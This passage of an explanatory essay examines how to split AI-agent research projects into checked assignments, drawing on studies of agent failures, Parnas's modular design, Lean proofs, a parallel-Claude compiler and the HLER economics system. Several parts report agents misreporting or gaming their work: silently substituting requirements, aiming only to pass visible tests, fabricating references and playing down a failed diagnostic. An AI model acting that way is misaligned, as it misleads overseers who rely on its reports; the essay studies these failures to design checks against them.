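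Smaller sub-tasks would not have fixed any of this, since one that only ran both methods on FrozenLake would have been just as uninformative. Sub-tasks can protect against such failures only if the person who designs them sees the problem. Human advice alone was not enough either. Researchers whom Trehan and Chopra consulted had warned that the first world-model project would need a lot of computation, but the planning stage still approved it for six hours on one graphics processor. Nobody had turned the warning into a requirement for the plan.

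The evaluation agent, also a model, recognised that FrozenLake was too easy and that the Dreamer baseline was broken, but only after the experiments were over. If the baseline had been a separate sub-task, the same model could have reported the problem before anyone built on it. *RECLAIM* documents a similar case with a newer model, MiniMax-M2.7, which wrote its own version of a paper's baseline. That version reached 54.2% where the paper reported 61.4%, and the model kept building on it. A rule that the baseline must come close to the published figure would have stopped both projects early. Model evaluation can still miss problems, as in the jailbreak project, where the degenerate outputs went unnoticed until a person stepped in.

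Agents' judgement seems to be improving more slowly than their engineering. In the July 2026 case studies, agents debugged their code, managed GPUs and ran large experiments, all of which the 2025 models had struggled with. Experts also found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting. But when the results contradicted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new approach or back out of a failing one, and they misjudged which feedback to act on. Assigning the coding more carefully would not have solved these problems.

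### Remedies without a comparison

Several of Trehan and Chopra's remedies divide the work into smaller tasks. The agent first wrote the code, then checked and tested it, and only then ran it. Separating writing from running let people and other agents intervene between the two. Trehan and Chopra also replaced the single hypothesis with a set, so that one failed experiment would not end the project. They conclude that splitting the coding into modular tasks "prevents error cascading".

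Their evidence does not establish this. They acknowledge that they ran no systematic ablations, which remove one feature at a time to see what it contributes. They were trying to submit a paper and changed the system as they went. They identified the six failure modes by observing four projects in three areas of machine learning, and did not count how often each occurred. The cases show that these failures happen and suggest how, but they cannot show how often a smaller piece would have helped.

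### Bad plans and bad execution

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) studied a larger sample of runs on simpler work. They gave 34 programming tasks to three agent frameworks, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The tasks involved collecting data from websites, analysing data and handling files. In each framework, one component plans the subtasks, another writes code for them, and a third runs the code. The systems succeeded in 100 of 204 runs, and three of the researchers read the logs of the 104 failures.

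Lu and colleagues sorted the causes by phase. Planning failed when the planner divided the task badly, repeated a subtask that had already failed, or set a subtask that the other components could not do. Execution failed because of faulty code, unused tools or missing software. In the third phase, the agent lost part of the conversation, returned the answer in the wrong form or ran out of turns. They illustrate the most common failure in each phase but do not report how many of the 104 failures occurred in each.

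The examples suggest different remedies. In one planning failure, the planner stopped to ask whether it should use linear analysis, which the task had already specified. Human-written subtasks would have removed that step. In an execution failure, an agent counting the functions listed on a web page assumed that every HTML tag of a certain type marked a function. It would have made the same assumption if a person had given it the subtask. In the third example, an extra space in a column name caused an error, and the agent tried one workaround after another until it reached the turn limit. A check after the first few attempts would have caught this.

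Rahman and colleagues' newer data do include counts. Of 6,967 mistakes in software engineering and computer use, 45% were faulty actions, such as invalid commands, and 24% were planning errors. But about two thirds of the faulty actions resulted from an earlier mistake. Among the first mistakes in each run, 46% were reasoning or planning errors. A team that counts error messages would therefore conclude that its agents mainly need help with execution, when many of the runs had already gone wrong because of a bad plan or a false assumption. These proportions depend on model judges, which agreed only moderately on whether a mistake was new or inherited. About 43% of failed runs also had no single decisive mistake.

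A good plan does not make execution reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

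### When an agent's errors stay in its context

The same experiment provides a reason to start each piece with a clean context. The models became less accurate over successive turns, which could have been due to the conversation's length or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues made a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of errors makes another error a plausible continuation.

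Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 performed well after a long, correct history but still did worse after one containing errors. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up context and introduced new errors. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better. That was easy in this task because a model needs only the current total to continue, but a research agent may need to refer to a decision made much earlier.

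The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since most current agents use reasoning models, the problem may already be solved.

Later evidence suggests it isn't, at least for some models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. Averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy fell by 36% in coding after five wrong answers and by 37% in spatial reasoning. All three models did worse on the spatial problems, including Gemini, which could reason before answering. But only Sonnet 4.6 was a 2026 model, and repeating a question in a chat is different from working on a project where tests and error messages reveal mistakes.

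Rahman and colleagues observed that in real software engineering runs, agents got a step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. This pattern fits self-conditioning, but a hard stretch of the task or a broken file would also produce several errors in a row. Software agents recovered more often than computer-use agents because failing tests pointed them to the fault. After a first mistake, they still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for computer-use agents.

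None of these studies repeats the controlled experiment on the strongest reasoning agents of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those agents is unknown. If the effect persists, the failure rate rises during a run, and splitting the work helps even without a check. Starting the next piece with a clean context also has little downside when that piece needs only a few files from the last one.

### A clean context and a faulty file

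A new agent still inherits the files, data and code that earlier agents left. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an error is removed from an agent's history but remains in its surroundings. They used a task in which the agent fills a grid, such as a weekly plan, and stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from the same point, with different versions of the history.

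With the history unchanged, the new agent got 50% of the next few entries right. Accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers edited the history to show the correct value being saved, while the grid still held the wrong one. It rose to 66% when they left the error visible and added a note with the correct value, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

In a second experiment, after an agent wrote to a database, the researchers controlled whether the change was actually there and whether the confirmation message reported success. When the change was missing, a message reporting success lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, the same message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

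Pakhomov and colleagues edited single messages and did not test a complete handoff between pieces, but nearly all the new agents were continuing another model's work, as they would in a divided project. Errors in the files are also common. In 393 of 1,074 grid runs that the first agent had declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's own records listed as saved. Starting the next piece with a clean context is therefore safe only if its input files have passed a check. If a known error has to stay in the files for now, the assignment should identify the wrong value and give the correct one, because a warning that only identified the wrong value had no clear effect.

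## Where to divide the work and what each assignment must say

Some places to divide a project are better than others, although the calculations so far treated all pieces of work as interchangeable. A bad division can cause errors that a single agent would not have made. Software engineers have faced this problem for more than fifty years, because one person rarely writes a large program alone.

### One program, two divisions

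The computer scientist David Parnas treated a module primarily as a work assignment and only secondarily as part of a program. *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (Parnas, 1971; journal version 1972) divides one small program in two ways. The program makes an index from lines of text by repeatedly moving the first word of each line to the end, then listing all the rotations in alphabetical order.

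The first division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines, the next rotates them, a third sorts them, a fourth prints the result, and a fifth runs the others in sequence. Small experiments suggested that most programmers would divide the program roughly this way. But the modules all work directly on shared tables in memory, so the programmers have to agree on the tables' format before they start. If someone later changes how the program stores the lines, every module has to change.

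In the second division, only one module depends on how the lines are stored, so a change of storage affects only that module. The others call its functions to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line five. The two finished programs might be identical when they run, but the divisions differ in how much the author of one part has to know about the others. Parnas therefore advised starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them from the rest. He thought it was almost always a mistake to start with a flowchart.

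*The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) traces the idea to a lunch at Philips. Jan, who was writing a compiler, asked the database expert Johan what it meant to open a file. Johan drew the layout of a data structure on a napkin, which Jan's team copied and filed. When the layout later changed, nobody updated the napkin, and the two products did not work together. Jan did need some of that information, so Parnas's eventual solution was a written interface that contained only what was unlikely to change. He tried it in a course with five modules, each built separately by four students. Of the 1,024 possible programs, he picked 25 at random, and all of them eventually ran.

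People also tend to divide research by flowchart, into a literature review, a design, data collection, analysis and a paper. This can work, but the names of the stages don't show which decisions affect several of them. In a survey study, the agent that builds the survey and the agent that analyses the responses both depend on the layout of the data table. If a person fixes the columns in advance, the agent doing the analysis doesn't need to know which survey tool was used.

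### Four rules for a cut

**Pieces should depend on each other as little as possible**, because an agent can leave out or misunderstand any dependency at a handoff. To compare two ways to divide the work, a person can list, for each, what the second agent would have to know about the first agent's work. A table with four named columns is easy to hand over, but if the second agent needs to know how and why the first one cleaned the data, one agent should probably do both jobs.

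**Each piece should end in a result that someone can test.** "Explore the literature" has no clear end, so a better assignment is "List the published experiments on this question since 2020, with each one's sample size and the sentence that reports its main effect." A checker can compare that list with the papers.

**A piece should be small enough for the agent to complete reliably, but not much smaller.** By the half-life formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes about 90% of four-hour tasks. Cutting each four-hour task into half-hour pieces would add seven handoffs.

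No two agents should make the same decision separately. A person can make the decision before work starts, or assign it to one agent and pass the answer to the others. Otherwise, each result may pass its own test but be inconsistent with the others. For example, one agent may count respondents who left a survey halfway, while another excludes them.

These rules can conflict, since smaller pieces usually have more dependencies. They come from engineering experience, and nobody seems to have tested them separately on research agents; the closest experiments use puzzles.

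### Measuring how tangled a problem is

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACONIC, a formal method for choosing where to divide problems made up of variables and constraints. In the paper's example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. An agent that schedules Charlie's meeting without considering Bob's may choose the afternoon and leave no time for Bob.

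ACONIC represents each variable as a point and connects two points if their variables appear in the same constraint. It then groups the variables into overlapping sets, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. At least one bag must contain all the variables in each constraint, and the bags that contain a given variable must be connected within the tree. An agent can then solve the bags separately, and the solutions combine into a solution of the whole problem if they agree on the variables they share.

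The difficulty of dividing a problem depends on its largest bag. For a graph G, the *treewidth* is the smallest possible size of the largest bag, minus one:

tw(G) = min (max |B|) − 1

Here B is a bag, the maximum is over the bags in one grouping, and the minimum is over all valid groupings. If four variables form a chain in which each constrains only its neighbours, bags of two are enough, so the treewidth is 1. If each of the four constrains all the others, they must stay in one bag, so the treewidth is 3 and the variables cannot be divided.

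Zhou and colleagues tested ACONIC on SATBench, a set of logic puzzles written as stories. An agent built a solution over several rounds. In the baseline it saw all the conditions in each round, while with ACONIC it saw only those in its current bag. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B. On Spider, where a model translates questions into database queries, ACONIC reached 56.1%, compared with 50.7% for Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning.

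The puzzle experiment isolates the effect of showing an agent less at a time, since nothing else differed. But it compared only one way of dividing the puzzles with not dividing them, so it can't show that minimising treewidth works better than another sensible division. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary constraint solver could solve the puzzles, and that many practical problems are too ambiguous to write down as a complete set of constraints.

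Models also make mistakes when they map the constraints. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, a study from the same university, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model draw the constraint graphs for 200 route-finding puzzles, and 68% were correct. When the model only described the variables and constraints, and a program built the graph from the description, 92.5% were correct. A research team could similarly have a model list a project's decisions and what each depends on, then use the list to decide where to divide the work. Nobody has shown that the list would be as accurate for a research project as for a puzzle.

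### Errors that come from dividing the work

Agents may lack context that another agent has, make incompatible assumptions, or do the same work twice. In an example from Anthropic's account of its multi-agent research system, subagents received a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage. One researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

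In June 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Cognition co-founder Walden Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone. In Yan's example, one agent builds the background for a copy of the video game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird, but the parts don't match because neither agent knew what style the other had chosen. According to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, Yan recommends giving each agent the full record of the others' work, because a short message leaves out earlier decisions.

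Anthropic's account, published the same month, was more favourable. In figures quoted on Arize's community forum, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. The team may therefore have done better partly because it used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent would.

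The two positions are largely compatible. Plushcap's summary of a comparison by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, notes that both companies' experience fits a distinction between reading and writing. Agents can search different topics in parallel without interfering with each other, but agents that write parts of the same program have to match each other's choices. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* reports that Cognition narrowed its rule in 2026 and now accepts extra agents for research or review as long as only one agent writes.

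Yan wants agents to share everything, whereas Parnas wanted module authors to know as little as possible about each other's work. Both were trying to prevent incompatible assumptions. Parnas's approach works if someone can identify the shared decisions beforehand, which is hard even for an expert. Thirty years after the index example, Parnas wrote that it still contained an overlooked shared decision. Every module assumed that the data consisted of strings of text, which ruled out a much faster way of sorting, and only one person had ever noticed. Sharing the full record removes the need to identify these decisions beforehand, but it gives each agent a long context that may contain earlier errors.

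*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a person's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine-learning theory. When the mathematics and experiment agents shared too much too early, both groups adopted the same framing and blind spots. The papers improved under a compromise in which the groups started from the same list of claims, worked separately, and exchanged results at set points. This is the builders' own experience, not the result of a controlled comparison.

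The best-known count of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. They read the logs of several popular multi-agent systems, mostly on programming and mathematics tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. In the spring 2025 version, about 42% of the failures were problems of specification and system design. Another 37% were misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or drifting off task, and 21% were missing or faulty verification.

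The 42% of failures in the first category include agents repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop. Single agents do this too, so we can't assume that better assignments could prevent all of these failures. More than half of the 37% comes from agents that drift off the task or act against their own reasoning, which single agents can also do. The study had no single-agent comparison, so neither figure shows how many failures came from dividing the work.

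### Lessons from crowdsourcing

Before LLM agents, researchers had tried dividing complex work among crowdworkers recruited online. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) compares that approach to chaining LLM calls. Around 30% of crowdworkers' results were low quality, and small changes in the instructions affected their output. Researchers responded by splitting tasks into series of very small ones.

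A system called Turkomatic let workers either solve a task or divide it into parts for others. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of reader's notes, unsupervised workers had trouble planning. Planning succeeded on a range of tasks when the workers were more knowledgeable and the people who requested the work could review and edit it along the way.

Later research found a limit to this approach. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) studied online teams that followed workflows to build web applications. The workflows helped the teams coordinate but often kept them from changing their plans. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021) gives two reasons. The constraints stopped workers from carrying out better solutions they had found, and working on separate steps led them to focus on their own part instead of the final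 product.

A research project is likely to run into the same problem, because early results often change what is worth doing next. If a pilot shows that nobody understands the question, finishing the remaining assignments as written would waste effort. An agent needs a way to report that its assignment no longer makes sense, and someone must be able to rewrite later assignments. People can also wait until after the pilot to write the next few assignments.

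### Do human plans beat model plans?

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Experts had already marked the intermediate steps essential to each task. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, turned these steps into readable subgoals, which the researchers corrected by hand. The same model also wrote plans itself, some in ordinary language and some in PDDL, a formal planning notation in which every step has preconditions and effects.

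The human plans averaged three subgoals, compared with 5.5 in the model's ordinary-language plans and 4.4 in its PDDL plans. In the ordinary-language plans, 29% of the steps had no counterpart in the human plan. GPT-5 nano did better with the human plans than with its ordinary-language plans, but only slightly better than with its PDDL plans. Using a stricter format therefore closed most of the gap without human planning.

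Even with the human subgoals, the agent completed every step in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. A third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. Execution was the larger problem for these agents, and dividing the tasks better could do little to fix it.

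The comparison probably favours the human plans, because the experts had marked steps known to complete the task, while the model planned from the home page. When the agent could revise its plan after trying the site, its success rate rose substantially, although the new plans resembled the human ones less. Part of the human advantage may therefore have come from knowing the website, which an agent can learn by exploring. The results also depend on a model's judgments, which matched the researchers' on 43 of the 50 final outcomes they checked.

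*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve a model's plan by editing it. The analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who worked on six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. GPT-3.5 Turbo drafted a plan for each errand. Three plans were faultless and three had flaws that the researchers knew about. Some participants could edit the plans and others had to accept them. Within each group, some could correct the agent's individual actions. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5.

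| Errand | Original plan | After editing | 
|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. The clearest improvement was in the currency errand, where the draft had put two transactions into one step but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Editing raised the share of correct results there from zero to 10–13%, so most people left the fault in place. In the alarm errand, editing lowered the share from 89–95% to 75–82%.

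People had trouble telling which plans were flawed. Only 3–21% of those who could not edit the flawed plans distrusted them, and one participant left most of the plans alone because "they looked fine". As in the web study, a good plan did not guarantee success, since the agent got the right result in only two thirds of the cases with a faultless plan.

The participants had no special knowledge of the errands or of how the agent turned steps into actions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old. A scientist dividing a project in their own field might do better, but neither study tests this or involves research. The studies do suggest that people add most when they know something about the setting that the model doesn't, and much less when they only look over a plausible plan and change what seems wrong. If a model drafts the division, a person would do better to check it against specific questions,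 such as whether the equipment exists and whether two pieces include the same decision.

### The contents of an assignment

The aim of an assignment should include how the result will be used. An agent that knows its table is for comparing two groups has a reason to notice if the groups are missing. The inputs should be specific files that have passed their checks, because an agent told to use "the data from the last stage" would have to guess which version that means.

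The limits cover time, money, tools, and the files the agent may change. They should also separate settled decisions from those the agent can make. Otherwise, an agent may reopen a shared decision or treat a suggestion as a requirement. An assignment can define a narrow result and still leave the method open. For example, a person can require a script that handles missing data correctly without prescribing how to write it.

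The assignment should specify the form of the result, including file names, columns and units, because the next agent has to use them. The acceptance test should be written before the work starts and apply to the result itself. If the agent can see the test, it can find its own errors before handing over the work, but it may also aim only to pass. A second test that it has not seen reduces that risk.

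Assignments also need stopping rules. Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that early versions of their system kept revising long after the results were good enough, which wasted money and sometimes made the results worse. Limiting the number of revision rounds prevents this. An agent that can't meet a requirement should stop and report the obstacle. Otherwise, it will often substitute something else without saying so, which is what ruined Trehan and Chopra's first world-model project.

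### The Village experiment in six assignments

A person could have divided the AI Village's study of trust in AI recommendations along these lines. Nobody has run the redesigned study below.

Some decisions affect several pieces, so the person makes them first. The research question is whether people trust an AI's recommendation more when it comes with a reason. Each respondent sees a recommendation either without a reason (condition A) or with one (condition B), and rates their trust from 1 to 7. The data table has four columns: respondent, condition, rating and finished. The agents have a survey tool, email, a Twitter account and some human helpers, but no money and no rooms.

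The person also plans for about 40 responses, close to the 39 that the agents collected. The agents' original 18 conditions would have had about two people each. Even with two groups of 20, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect, so the study would be a pilot at best.

| Assignment | Inputs | Limits | Result | Acceptance test |
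|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | The decisions above and the list of resources | Two conditions, one outcome | One-page plan with a scenario, a hypothesis and the planned comparison | Every resource in the plan is on the list, and each group should get about 20 people |
| 2. Texts | Accepted plan | No promise of payment, confidentiality or ethics approval | Texts A and B and the rating question | A file comparison shows that the texts differ only in the reason |
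| 3. Survey | Accepted texts and the column list | No recruiting; delete test responses after acceptance | Working link that assigns each person to A or B at random, and an export of the data | After 20 test responses, every row has the condition that was shown, and both conditions occur |
| 4. Analysis | Accepted plan and the column list | No real data | Script that compares the groups | The script finds a difference planted in invented data, and stops if a condition is missing |
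| 5. Recruitment | Accepted survey link | Approved channels only, no made-up addresses; stop at 40 responses or on the closing date | Exported responses and a log of invitations | A script counts the finished rows and finds no test responses |
| 6. Report | Responses, accepted script and plan | No new comparisons presented as planned | Short paper with its limitations | Every number matches the script's output |

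The third assignment would have caught the missing condition. The agents' survey never assigned anyone to a condition, so all 20 test rows would have lacked one, and recruitment could not have started. The test would almost never reject a working survey, because the chance that random assignment puts all 20 test responses in the same condition is about two in a million.

The fourth assignment gives a second chance to catch the problem. Its agent works from the column list rather than the survey, so the script would stop when it read an export without conditions. This only helps if someone runs the script on the test export before recruitment begins, which the orchestrator could do automatically. Assignments 3 and 4 can run at the same time because their agents share only the plan and the four columns. If the survey tool is unsuitable, one agent can replace it without affecting the analysis.

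Tests based on the column list can't reveal a column that the person forgot. The person can reduce this risk by working backwards from the final comparison. For example, comparing the average ratings of two groups requires a rating and a group for every respondent, so the table needs both columns and the survey has to produce them.

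## Checks between the pieces, by machine and by people

The tests in the redesigned survey study are short scripts, each written to catch a particular mistake. Mathematicians have a much stronger check in proof assistants such as Lean, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Lean also makes a proof easy to divide. A person writes a blueprint, a chain of lemmas (smaller results) that together lead to the theorem, and states each lemma in Lean's language. Each lemma can then go to a different agent.

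### Proofs that a program can check

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes makes a small example. The blueprint could contain two lemmas:

1. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor.
2. For any n, no prime up to n divides n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n.

The theorem is that for every n there is a prime larger than n. The first lemma implies that n! + 1 has a prime factor, and the second implies that this factor is larger than n. Lean lets users leave a marked gap where a proof should go, so one agent can derive the theorem from the two lemmas while two others are still proving them. The three agents share only the statements of the lemmas, which is the kind of narrow interface that Parnas recommended, and writing those statements in Lean makes them unambiguous.

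Lean rejects any faulty proof an agent submits, so c is 1 in the retry formula. Every accepted piece is therefore correct, no matter how unreliable the agent is, and failed attempts waste only time.

Lean checks the proof against the statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Suppose someone mistypes the theorem as "for every n there is a prime smaller than n + 3". This is true, because 2 is always such a prime, so Lean would accept a proof of it, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes. Other mistakes become apparent because no agent can finish the piece they affect. For example, if the person's definition counted 1 as a prime, the second lemma would be false, since 1 divides everything.

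Agents can now produce such proofs for very hard problems. In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof of it made with Claude. Readers have to trust Lean and examine the statement and its definitions, but they do not have to trust the agent or follow its argument.

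### A trusted compiler as a check

Most software and nearly all empirical research lack a formal statement of what counts as correct. Programmers sometimes have a good substitute, an older program that already does the same job. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 that depended on such a program. At Anthropic, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

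Each agent chose its own work, without Carlini or an orchestrating agent dividing it up. The agents ran in loops, and each picked what seemed the next most obvious problem and claimed it by writing a file to a shared folder so that the others would choose something else. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. The tests in effect supplied the sub-tasks, because as long as many separate tests were failing, every agent could work on a different one.

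This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the fault down. Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

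An agent that halves the list of suspect files with each build needs about ten builds to find one faulty file among 1,000. But this works only if the fault lies in a single file. Some pairs of files failed only when combined, and if halving puts the two files in different groups, both groups pass. The project needed another technique to find these pairs.

Researchers can sometimes do the same. If a new analysis gives a strange result, they can replace its data cleaning with a published version, then its estimation, and see which replacement changes the result. They can't do this for a step that nobody has done before.

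Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that changes had to pass. The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but even with all its optimisations on, its code was slower than GCC's with none. It also uses GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. A test of whether the kernel starts would pass whether GCC or the new compiler handled that stage.

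Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation. In this project, a person set the goal, specified some of the design and built the checks, and the agents divided the work themselves until the checks no longer separated one bug from another.

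### Three gates and fixed code in economics

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) is a system that produces an economics paper from a dataset. It relies on people and ordinary code for checks because empirical economics has no proof assistant and a new study has no reference answer. Eight agents audit the data, profile it, propose questions, build the sample, assess the research design, estimate the effects, draft the paper and review it. In *HLER* (2026), the first paper on the system, the agents propose questions only after establishing which variables exist, how many values are missing and how the rest are distributed. The system then screens the questions for feasibility, and a person chooses one. Later, an automated review can send the paper back for more analysis and revision.

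Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared HLER with a baseline that had the same agent roles but fewer constraints. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical prompts for the shared reasoning agents. In HLER, fixed code in the statistical language R built the sample and ran the estimates, while in the baseline the model wrote its own code for both steps. HLER also had three human gates, at which a lead researcher approved the question, the identification strategy (the argument for treating a pattern in the data as cause and effect) and the publication of the paper. The baseline moved from each stage to the next automatically.

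The researchers had to choose the question before seeing any results and approve the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates. Zhu and colleagues compare this to pre-registration, in which scientists publish their analysis plan in advance so that they can't adjust it to get the result they want. Here the software enforces the order, whereas pre-registration usually depends on the scientist's self-discipline.

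The experiment had 280 runs. In the main 200, each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets, and the other 80 tested the gates and the fixed code separately. Three reviewers with doctorates in economics or quantitative social science judged every output without knowing which version produced it. They decided by majority whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification was credible, and whether the text agreed with the estimates and cited real sources.

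Of the 100 baseline runs, 72 had a critical failure, compared with 16 of the 100 HLER runs. The reviewers assigned each failed run one main cause. The most common cause in the baseline was fabricated references or facts (21 runs), followed by text that contradicted the results (18), questions the data could not answer (17) and flawed identification (15). Each of these causes accounted for three to five HLER runs.

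In one HLER run, the system proposed to study whether a Chinese medical insurance scheme for rural residents had reduced inflammation, measured by a blood test. It would compare rural people, who could join the scheme, with urban people, who could not, before and after the scheme began. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. The question passed the first gate, but the fixed code then found that the trends had clearly not been parallel beforehand. In early drafts, the agents played this down and suggested that restricting the sample might fix it. Later rounds of automated review identified it as a serious defect, and at the last gate the lead researcher refused to approve the paper.

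A standard test in the fixed code found the problem, rather than the model or the person. The human gate kept the system from explaining the result away. A program could also have done this by ending any run that failed the test, but a person can judge whether an unusual case deserves an exception.

### What the comparison isolates

The drop from 72% to 16% measures the combined effect of gates and fixed code. Both versions divided the work into the same roles, so the drop is not evidence that dividing research helps. The 80 additional runs were meant to separate the effects of gates and fixed code, using two of the datasets and 20 runs for each combination.

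| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data work | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Model writes the code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Averaged over the rows and columns, the gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and the fixed code lowered it by 30. With so few runs, the evidence for the gates alone is fairly weak. If the gates made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still appear about one time in ten, compared with about one in eighty for the fixed code. When the code was fixed, removing the gates added only three failures in 20 runs.

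Zhu and colleagues see tentative signs that fixed code and gates reinforce each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by 50 points, while removing each one separately raised it by 15 and 25. The extra ten points amount to two runs, and they disappear if the effects multiply, as one would expect of two independent filters. Fixed code alone halved the baseline failure rate of 70%, and gates alone cut it by about a third. Multiplying these effects gives a rate of about 23% with both in place, compared with the observed 20%.

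It is also unclear why the fixed code helped so much. Data-handling errors were the main cause of only one failure in each version of the main experiment, even though the baseline's model wrote all its own data code. Bad code may have contributed to failures that the reviewers put in another category, such as text that contradicted the results. Fixed code also runs the same diagnostic tests every time, as it did in the insurance study, while a model that writes its own analysis may omit them.

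HLER's human gates used approval agents as well as the lead researcher. The baseline had no approval agents, so part of the effect attributed to human judgement may come from additional checks by the same model.

Zhu and colleagues predicted that the constraints would help most on the datasets least familiar to the model. As a rough measure of familiarity, they counted publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

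| Dataset | Publications | Baseline failures | HLER failures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (health data on 500,000 people) | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 81% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 78% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 69% |
| Liaoning population registers, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% | 82% |

The gain was largest for the historical registers, at 72 percentage points, and smallest for the retirement study, at 44, even though the retirement study has far fewer publications than the two larger surveys. HLER removed almost the same share of failures from the best-known dataset as from the least known. The baseline failed more often on the historical data, so there were more failures to remove. That higher failure rate is a good reason to add checks to unfamiliar work, but the experiment doesn't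 show that each check works better there.

### Stopped runs and sound papers

The reviewers found the identification credible in only 65% of HLER runs, but 16% of runs counted as failures. The failure rate was lower because a run failed if a defective paper got through. If the lead researcher stopped a run because of a flaw, as in the insurance study, it counted as a success.

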